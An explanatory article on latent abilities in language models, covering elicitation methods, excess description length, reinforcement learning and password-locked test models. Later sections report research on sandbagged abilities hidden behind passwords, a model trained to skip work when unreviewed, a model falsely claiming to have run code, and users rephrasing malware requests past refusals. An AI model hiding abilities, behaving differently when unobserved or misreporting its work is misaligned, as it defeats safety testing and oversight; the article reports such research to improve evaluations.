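# Unused abilities in trained AI models, and what the history of unused inventions says about them

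## What it means for an ability to be present but unused

A latent ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is something the trained model could do but does not do in ordinary use. A better-worded request, access to some piece of software, or a little further training may bring it out. Many people in the field call all such abilities together a capability overhang. Latent abilities matter for safety because developers and governments test models for dangerous skills before release, and a test that misses a latent ability makes a model look safer than it is. They also affect how fast AI can change, since people can discover new abilities in an existing model without building another one. Historians of technology know of similar cases, in which people understood a device for centuries before making much use of it.

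### How one set of weights can behave in many ways

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a long calculation that takes in text and produces text. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random and change during training. A training program feeds in a stretch of text from an enormous collection, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Tens of thousands of chips or more repeat this for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

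Predicting text well takes more than grammar. The next words of a chess commentary depend on the position on the board, and the last line of a worked sum depends on the arithmetic, so training tends to build whatever skills help predict such text. Nobody lists these skills beforehand, and training doesn't produce a list of them, so a company can own a model without knowing what it can do.

Post-training is all the training after the base model. It turns a model that continues text into a product. Developers fine-tune the model on a comparatively small set of example conversations. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

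At every stage the model computes the same thing:

P(next token | text so far; w)

Here w stands for all the weights. The software that runs the model usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Anything that changes the model's behaviour has to change the text so far, the weights, or the way the software draws and selects outputs.

A prompt changes the text that the model continues. A base model given only a question may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. If the same question follows three others with careful answers, a careful answer becomes the likely continuation. Tools also change the text. When the model writes a line of code, software can run it and add the result to the text, so the model continues from a correct figure that it might have got wrong unaided. Post-training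 changes the model's weights, and so changes what it does by default.

The shift can be cheap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an early case in his newsletter on AI research (Clark (2023), *Import AI 321*). Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on instructions and answers they had generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The data cost about $500 and the fine-tuning about $100. In a blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 match-ups and text-davinci-003 won 89. A hundred dollars of training is far too little to teach a model English or general knowledge, so most of what Alpaca drew on was probably already in LLaMA. But Clark suspected that Alpaca also gained from imitating a much more expensive model, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its skill came from each source.

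### The vocabulary

Someone who spoke Polish until she was six but not since has a latent ability. She cannot order dinner on her first evening in Kraków, but she can by the end of the week. For a model, the definition includes whatever it could do with its present weights or a very small change to them. The vagueness of "very small" is a real problem, because enough further training would give a model many skills that it never had.

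Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompts, tools, more computing time or light further training. Similarly, a doctor may learn more by asking a patient what he swallowed this morning than by asking whether he is on any medication.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance on a test and the best the same model could reach with better elicitation. A runner who takes 15 seconds over 100 metres in boots on wet grass, and could do it in 12.5 in spikes on a track, has a gap of 2.5 seconds. The gap is harder to measure for a model because, while good running conditions are roughly known, nobody knows the best possible combination of prompts, tools and light training. When testers find a better method, the improvement they measure is therefore only a minimum for the gap.

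A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It helps the model roughly as a calculator, a filing cabinet and a to-do list help an accountant, who could not finish a tax return in her head. A scaffold is one kind of complement, which is anything else that must exist before an ability or an invention is useful. A complement can be equipment, such as the socket an electric kettle needs, but it can also be a material, a skill or a buyer.

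### Absent, undiscovered or unadopted

Suppose that nobody uses a certain model to check building plans against fire regulations. An outsider who sees only that cannot tell which of these situations holds:

| Situation | Could good elicitation bring the ability out? | Does anyone know of it? | What would change matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | There is nothing to know | Substantial new training, or a new model |
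| Undiscovered | Yes | No | Somebody tries the right thing |
| Unadopted | Yes | Yes, but few people use it | A missing complement, or a reason to bother |

One clear success shows that a model has an ability, once the tester has ruled out luck and a memorised answer. Failures are much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, a tester who makes 20 independent attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. This calculation assumes that the tester is already using a prompt that sometimes works.

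Whether an ability counts as undiscovered also depends on whose knowledge counts. In *The Overhang* (2026), Ethan Mollick describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a copy of his forthcoming book and asking for a trailer. Without clear instructions, the model opened Blender, a 3D modelling program, built an animated scene, added a script, voices and music, and delivered a film 45 minutes later. Mollick writes about AI regularly, but he had not known beforehand that the model could operate Blender. Engineers at OpenAI may have known. On the strict definition, an undiscovered ability is one that nobody knows of, and the Blender episode shows only that a well-informed user did not know of this one.

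Non-adoption is easier to document. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among people who paid for the business version of ChatGPT and used it at least monthly, 19% had never used its data analysis, 14% its reasoning mode and 12% its search. OpenAI builds and sells these features, so the abilities were already known.

The difference matters a lot for safety. An unadopted ability can still transform an industry later, but testers can include it in their list of abilities to check, which they can't do with an ability nobody has discovered.

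### Why an ability lies dormant

The simplest reason an ability goes unused is that nobody has tried to use it. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so people try the ones that occur to them. For instance, somebody had to think of asking a model to reason step by step before it answered. Models have also learned something of Bayesian reasoning, the Toyota production system and Rogerian therapy from their training data, but in Mollick's experience they rarely offer such methods unless the user knows to ask.

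Even when people have thought of using an ability, it can go unused because a complement it needs is missing. GPT-6 Astra needed Blender to make its scene, and for a later version of the trailer it operated a separate video generator through Mollick's browser. With only a chat window, the same weights could have written a script and little more. The missing complement can also be part of the user's circumstances. OpenAI found that people in some countries used ChatGPT much more intensively than people in others, and listed internet connections, the price of access, language coverage, digital skills and the availability of training among the possible reasons.

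An ability may also go unused because nobody would gain from using it, or because those who would gain can't pay for it. This cause is harder to recognize from outside, because an ability with no worthwhile use looks just like one that people have been slow to adopt. Hero of Alexandria's steam-driven sphere is the usual historical example, although missing complements could also explain why it went unused. The causes often occur together, because people don't look for uses when they expect no gain, and nobody builds the complement for a use that nobody has imagined.

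Developers sometimes deliberately train a model not to use an ability it has. For example, they train models to refuse requests for malware. Users who rephrase the request or break it into small steps still sometimes get the malware, which shows that the ability is still present.

### From hardware overhang to capability overhang

People used the word "overhang" for hardware before they applied it to abilities. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies the term to a world that already has plenty of computers when somebody first works out how to program powerful AI, so that a large number of such systems could run at once. Many copies of the first such system would then soon be running, because its owners could divert existing machines to them. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes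 the new method, describing better algorithms that suddenly get far more out of the computers people already have.

In a hardware overhang, computing power is unused and the ability does not exist yet, whereas in a capability overhang, the ability is already in a trained model's weights.

The term "hardware overhang" has never been used consistently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* (March 2023) describes asking friends what it meant and getting several different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The paper argues that this definition is useless, because very little hardware would be needed with good enough methods. It proposes a narrower meaning, the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

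The July 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* falls somewhere between the two ideas. It uses "overhang" to mean an ability to build transformative AI that goes unused because no one has realised it is possible. The argument was mostly arithmetic. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so they could easily afford a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger. The author expected GPT-3 to prompt projects of that size within months.

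Nine months later, in the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, its author wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" these fears. The author still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but had underestimated how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets, even after the demonstration.

Clark is the writer most closely associated with the newer phrase. He was using it by 28 November 2022, when he discussed in *Import AI 310* (2022) a list of 137 abilities that appear in language models as they grow, and remarked that the "capabilities overhang" was becoming more significant everywhere. ChatGPT came out two days later, and within weeks technology journalists had borrowed the term to explain the excitement. Their use already stretched its meaning from abilities that nobody had found to abilities that the public had only just got access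 to.

Clark made his best-known statement when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. He wrote that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a capability overhang, meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that people would find out over the coming years by "collective discovery". He added that the full range of possible misuse was unknown for the same reason. This is a strong claim about undiscovered abilities because it applies to abilities unknown to the developer as well as the public.

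By January 2026 the term "overhang" was also being used in business. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had heard the concept come up repeatedly at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* described Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Fidji Simo making much the same argument, that users rather than models were now the bottleneck.

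OpenAI also tried to measure the gap by counting the tokens its models used for reasoning and comparing users on the same paid plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. This shows a real difference in habits, but, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote, it compares users with one another and not with the limit of what the model can do. It also does not show that the heavy users got seven times the benefit. Someone who asks easy questions has no need for long chains of reasoning.

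The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), is more skeptical. If people open a product a couple of times a week and cannot think what to do with it on an average day, talk of a gap seems to him like a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that plainly meets a demand. His suspicion is fair, because OpenAI sells the usage that it says is missing. But his point does not show that the abilities are absent. He attributes their disuse to a lack of benefit, while OpenAI emphasizes access, skill and incentive.

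Clark's claim and OpenAI's need different evidence. New discoveries about old models would support Clark's claim, but usage figures cannot. The word "overhang" is still used in both senses. Mollick defines it by what people do with models, but in the same essay he tells the Blender story, which is about an ability he had not known of.

Another essay, *On Overhangs and Technological Change*, applies the idea to history in general. It defines an overhang as any resource that builds up far beyond what some new process needs, so that the process runs very fast once it starts. The main example is the Mongol conquest of Eurasia. Horses, riders and open land had long been available, but the conquest began only when one group combined them with stirrups, compound bows and a way of organising for war. According to the essay, such changes are abrupt when several ingredients must be combined and when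 the new thing has to reach a certain size before it can spread, whereas a slightly better weapon may just spread from one army to the next. The essay's cases all involve violent change, so they cannot show how often a long build-up ends that way, and the failed forecast of 2020 shows that it need not.

Still, the essay suggests asking of both a language model and an ancient machine what was missing and what happened when it arrived. The answers probably depend on each other, since anyone can copy a useful prompt in seconds, while a trained workforce or a network of power stations takes years to build.

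## How to tell an ability that was present from one that training added

To decide whether an ability was latent, testers need to measure how large a change it took to bring it out. Test scores before and after training are not enough, because two models can both fail a test, go through the same training and both pass, even though one had the skill all along and the other learned it from the training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information a model has to take from the examples before it succeeds. If the model already has the ability, it needs only enough information to identify which of its skills the task calls for. Otherwise, it has to learn the skill itself from the examples, which takes much more information.

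For a dangerous skill, the distinction affects who could obtain it. Someone with a few examples and little money could bring out a latent skill, but adding the skill to a model that lacks it would take more good examples and more computing power.

### Counting the bits

The measure builds on a model's loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the right answer. For a probability p, the loss in bits is −log₂ p, so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 2 bits and a probability of 81% gives about 0.3. The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the right answer if they can already see the model's prediction, so the message is short when the prediction is confident and correct.

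Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the first answer, compressed according to the model's prediction, and both of them then train their copies on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this for every answer. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the number of bits she sent equals the sum of the losses. But even the finished model is a little unsure about new questions, so some of those bits went on uncertainty that training could not remove. Subtracting them leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

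EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before the model learns from it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second example before the model learns from it, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If training goes through the examples several times, the sum includes only the first pass.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.0 bits on some task and finish with a loss of 0.3. Model A's losses on its five training examples are 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Model B's loss falls evenly over 1,000 examples.

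| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5 | 1,000 |
| Sum of the losses | 3.3 bits | about 1,150 bits |
| Examples × final loss | 1.5 bits | 300 bits |
| EDL | 1.8 bits | about 850 bits |

Nearly all of Model A's improvement came from one example, which suggests that it already had the ability. This can't be seen from the scores before and after training alone, because the models improved by the same amount.

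A low EDL is evidence of a latent ability only if performance improved. Suppose somebody labels pictures by choosing one of four labels at random. Encoding each label takes 2 bits when it first appears in training, and encoding a new picture's label after training still takes 2 bits, so the EDL is about zero. This remains true if the model memorises every label in the training set, because memorised random labels don't help it predict the labels of new pictures.

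Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to show why a single example can be enough. The replies "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct, and a model that can add may not know which kind the user wants. Choosing among three equally likely kinds takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which one example can supply. A model can't learn a skill with many separate parts so quickly. If a task requires ten facts and each example contains one of them at random, the model will need about 29 examples on average to see all ten.

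Besides the total EDL, testers can look at how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When an ability is latent, extra examples soon add almost nothing, so the EDL per example falls steadily. When a model is learning something new, it can rise for a while as the model collects the parts it needs to handle new cases. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, before training it on a related task. The related task then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and learning followed the pattern of a latent ability. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers knew what they had added.

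Answer formats can distort the measurement. A model may write "The answer is 12" when the examples contain only "12", and it will learn the shorter format quickly whether or not it can do the sum. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that carries the answer. EDL also doesn't measure how valuable an improvement is. Researchers can measure that with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have given the same improvement.

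### How small the change can be

In *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Unlocking an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one.

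Another approach is to limit how many parameters (weights) training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. This recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

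In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights. They trained only 13 numbers, which fixed matrices turned into a coordinated change across the whole network. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of plain text, so they can't contain the arithmetic needed to solve the problems.

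The GSM8K result probably overstates the gain. Morris and colleagues also compare results on harder tests, using a published baseline in which the same model scores 88% on GSM8K before the added training. Some of the 15-point improvement may therefore have come from how the questions were presented or the answers formatted. The broader comparison is more convincing. Across six maths tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every weight raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen needed fewer parameters than Meta's Llama at every size, and they suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

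The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on GSM8K solutions instead of rewarding correct answers, training 13 parameters raised its score to only 83%. They think this is because a written solution includes many irrelevant details, such as its wording, and the model has to learn to imitate those too. A reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeded.

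To compare such different methods, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how long a computer program must be to reach a given score when it has access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a few adjusted weights. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. But reaching the best performance they found with a pre-trained model often took megabytes or gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, much shorter programs could reach the same level. So an ability can be partly present, when a short program is enough to produce a rough version of it but a polished version takes a much longer one.

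The size of the model matters too. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The version with 32 billion weights became substantially better at reasoning. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse, although they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. They seem to have learned how a long solution reads but not how to produce a correct one. Twenty-nine solutions are far too few to teach mathematics from scratch, so the largest model must have had most of the skill already.

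Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied the same idea to hidden habits. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, but an earlier team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, using an adapter (a small set of extra weights). When they trained only 5% of the adapter's parameters, the model's score for false claims was 64% of its score with the whole adapter trained. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. Training the whole adapter removed the difference, because the model then had enough freedom to learn any of the three. Testers therefore have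 to keep the training weak to find out which behaviours were already present.

### Bringing out a concept without correct answers

Even a single labelled example tells a model something about the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without correct labels altogether. Suppose that a teacher has a pile of unmarked maths solutions. Their algorithm marks a few of them, typically eight, at random. It then takes one solution after another, asks a pre-trained model how it would mark this one given the marks on the others, and revises earlier marks that no longer fit. The algorithm looks for the set of marks with the highest value of

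U = α × P − I

P is higher when the model can predict each mark from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked "correct", and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the algorithm could score well by giving every solution the same mark. Once the algorithm has found a good set of marks, the researchers fine-tune the model on them.

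This method worked as well as training on the true labels for judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also gave the model pairs of blog posts and asked which one a man had written. The model reached 80% accuracy, again matching training on true labels, while human annotators reached 60%. The results looked so good that the team suspected a mistake. They removed the true labels from the data files and reran the algorithm, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

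Since nobody supplied correct answers, the model must already have had a usable idea of what a correct solution looks like. But the method can find only ideas that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues invented a poetry judge who always prefers the poem that mentions the sun. Their algorithm did no better than chance at predicting this judge's choices, because nothing in the task description suggested such an unusual preference.

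A more worrying failure occurs when the model has several plausible ideas and the method picks the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of related methods in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, including one that needs less computation than that of Wen and colleagues and often produces labels about as accurate. Most methods sorted political claims by political leaning rather than by truth, even though the prompt clearly asked for truth. No method reliably handled all the difficulties they tested. People would use these methods mainly where they lack correct answers to check against, so they might not notice such a failure.

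### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each final answer. If every attempt fails, the marks don't favour any of them, so this training should mainly strengthen things the model already does occasionally. But practice on easier problems might also improve the model until it sometimes solves a harder one, and training could then build on that success.

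Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill is new. Most of them measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Imagine a base model that has a 5% chance of solving any of 100 problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is over 99%. After training, the model solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, while its pass@100 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, although it can solve fewer problems than before.

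Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On another test, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

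A model given 128 attempts at a numerical answer may guess it by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at reasoning they could already do. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised performance whether the model had few or many attempts at each problem, so it seems to have added new ways of solving problems. This makes sense because a full solution can carry much more information than a mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit per attempt.

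Greater reliability can still change what people can do with a model. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish the task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time. A user would reasonably call this a new ability, even if the model could already perform every step. Choosing the best of many attempts helps only when someone can recognise a correct one. Reinforcement learning can therefore have large effects even if it mostly draws out latent ability.

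### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out existing skills, it might work even when the rewards are wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about how to do mathematics, so the skill had to come from another source.

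There are several explanations for why training with random rewards improved Qwen's maths scores. *Spurious Rewards* points to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can go. It argues that this rule favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen included a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test problems in the training data, and found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or harmed it. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The review also describes a third explanation, that random rewards harm stronger models less because more of the answers they happen to reward are correct.

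In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems, which made memorised answers a less likely explanation. They compared two copies of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. One copy came from the end of general pre-training and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun to train on more carefully chosen material. Both copies then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. In its best run, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier copy never got above 9.5%.

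Since the copies received the same training, the difference must come from what each could already do. The best of 16 runs is a poor guide to what usually happens, and someone has to look at the scores to pick it. But that choice supplies at most 4 bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random strings of tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics, so it probably helped by prompting the model to use skills it already had.

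Mao and colleagues propose testing for latent ability by training a model with rewards for correct answers. They found that models with the same ordinary score can differ in latent ability. Two copies of OLMo both got 3.5% of the arithmetic problems right before this training. After it, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

### New solutions after longer or harder training

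Several groups have since reported that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it didn't have before. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a project that ran this training for unusually long. Its models kept learning to solve new problems on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but stopped improving on others.

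*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and reports that some became solvable after the base model had failed them 256 times in a row. The model also gradually lost the ability to solve other problems, so its overall score could fall even as it learned something. This is a good reason not to treat a lower pass@256 as proof that nothing new appeared. However, a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so the base model might have solved some of the newly solvable problems in a second batch of attempts.

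*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The researchers found problems near or beyond the limit of what each model could solve, gave the model a teacher's guidance with those problems, and then used reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Because the teacher supplied extra information, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a stronger model's solutions can add abilities.

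Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on easy problems, hard problems or a mixture, then gave it 128 attempts at each problem in a test from maths olympiads. The original model solved 68.8% of them. Training on hard problems raised this to 69.9%, while training on the mixture lowered it to 67.9% and on easy problems to 66.4%. When they trained on hard problems for four times as long, the model solved more and more of the problems that the original had never solved, but its overall score fell because it was forgetting how to solve easier ones.

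The balance between learning and forgetting would depend on the test. A base model can already solve most familiar mathematics problems if it has enough attempts, so training could make it forget many solutions. It has little to forget on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, where any new solutions are easy to see. This explanation is plausible, but the best overall gain in these experiments was only about one percentage point, in a small model.

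Nguyen and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves a model close to where it started. They could predict the trained models' outputs quite accurately by assuming that outputs changed in proportion to changes in the weights. The same assumption failed badly for models trained on worked examples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that, in arithmetic, reinforcement learning changed the model's final outputs rather than its internal representation of reasoning errors.

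Current evidence suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing skills reliable, and that long or well-targeted runs can add some new ones. But most of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so it doesn't show how much the leading companies' models gain from far larger training runs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers separately track three things that a single score combines: whether training keeps rare correct solutions, whether it makes common ones more reliable, and whether it finds new ones.

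### When no small change works

If a small change makes a model succeed on problems it has not seen, the ability was already present or nearly so. The problems have to be new because a model could pass a short test after a tiny update by memorising the answers. Even 208 bits can store the answers to 104 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

When no small change works, it's much harder to know what to conclude. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program that would make a model succeed. Researchers can find programs that work, but each one sets only an upper limit on that length, since someone may later find a shorter one.

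Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 29 worked solutions helped it little or made it worse, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that the model had no latent reasoning ability. But Morris and colleagues raised the same model's average maths score by almost ten points by training 13 parameters. The two experiments may have used different tests, but the training method clearly matters.

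A method can also miss an ability or habit that researchers know is present. Kane and colleagues trained one model to leave tasks unfinished when its instructions suggested that nobody would review the work. When they then trained 5% of its parameters on examples of unfinished work, the model struggled to pick up the habit, as did models without it.

EDL has the same weakness, because it depends on the training method. If a tester makes the updates too small, the loss may take 1,000 examples to fall even when the ability was there from the start. EDL would then be high, like Model B's 850 bits, and the model would seem to have learned something new. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the training method fixed when comparing models, but a fixed method can still be poor at bringing out a particular ability. Their theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need more work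 to apply to reinforcement learning.

Researchers can measure how often a method misses existing abilities by hiding some in a model, for example behind a password, and checking whether the method recovers them.

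## Controlled experiments on abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

Researchers who hide an ability in a model know that it is there, so they can score an elicitation method by how much of the hidden performance it recovers:

recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) ÷ (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly when locked and 80% when unlocked. A method that raises the locked model to 65% has recovered 75% of the gap. With an ordinary model, a tester would know the 20% and the 65% but not the 80%, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap remained.

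### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the standard design because they knew of too few natural cases to study systematically. For computer code, they built a locked model in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a capable coding model with 7 billion weights on answers from GPT-4, which made it better at the task.
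2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model, with 1 billion weights, to imitate the capable one. This weaker model at least attempted the problems, but usually got them wrong.
3. They collected answers from both models. They added a password to the problems that went with the good answers, and left it out of the problems that went with the bad ones.
4. They trained the original capable model on both sets.

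The finished model writes good code when it sees the password and bad code when it doesn't. The password contains no information about programming, so the ability must be in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability only if some prompt brings it out without supplying it. A prompt that included a French dictionary, for example, would not show that a model could translate French words.

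Researchers then tried to unlock password-locked models by fine-tuning them without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. This fits the idea behind excess description length, since a full solution contains far more information than a choice among four options.

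The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but usually stayed well below its own performance with the password, however many it was trained on. Developers sometimes test a new model by fine-tuning it on outputs from an older one, as Anthropic did with Claude 3. Such a test could miss some of the new model's abilities.

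Unlocking also spread between subjects. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and unlocking spread considerably even when each subject had its own password. But training on demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a correct answer but can't produce one. This recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on maths, because the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

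### Changing what happens inside the model

Testers with access to a model's internals can also steer it, which means changing its activations while it runs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes text, and that later layers use. Unlike the weights, they vary with the input. Researchers usually record the average activations in two situations, such as with and without a password, and then shift the model's activations in the direction of the difference.

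In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on multiple-choice and coding tasks. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on the coding tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

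Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how researchers did it. They measured how far a model's activations lay along the direction that separates locked from unlocked behaviour. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, this position was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they moved it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply around 61% of the way, near +31. Another common kind of steering sets the position to zero, which is only 29% of the way, and it recovered 26% of the accuracy gap.

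Their own method, reference-grafting, sets the position to its unlocked value, wherever it started, at a few layers chosen by a search. They tested it with school science questions on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A random direction recovered almost nothing, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model arbitrarily.

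The most direct check used the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. Grafting recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. So steering can work on multiple-choice questions, but how well it works depends on the model.

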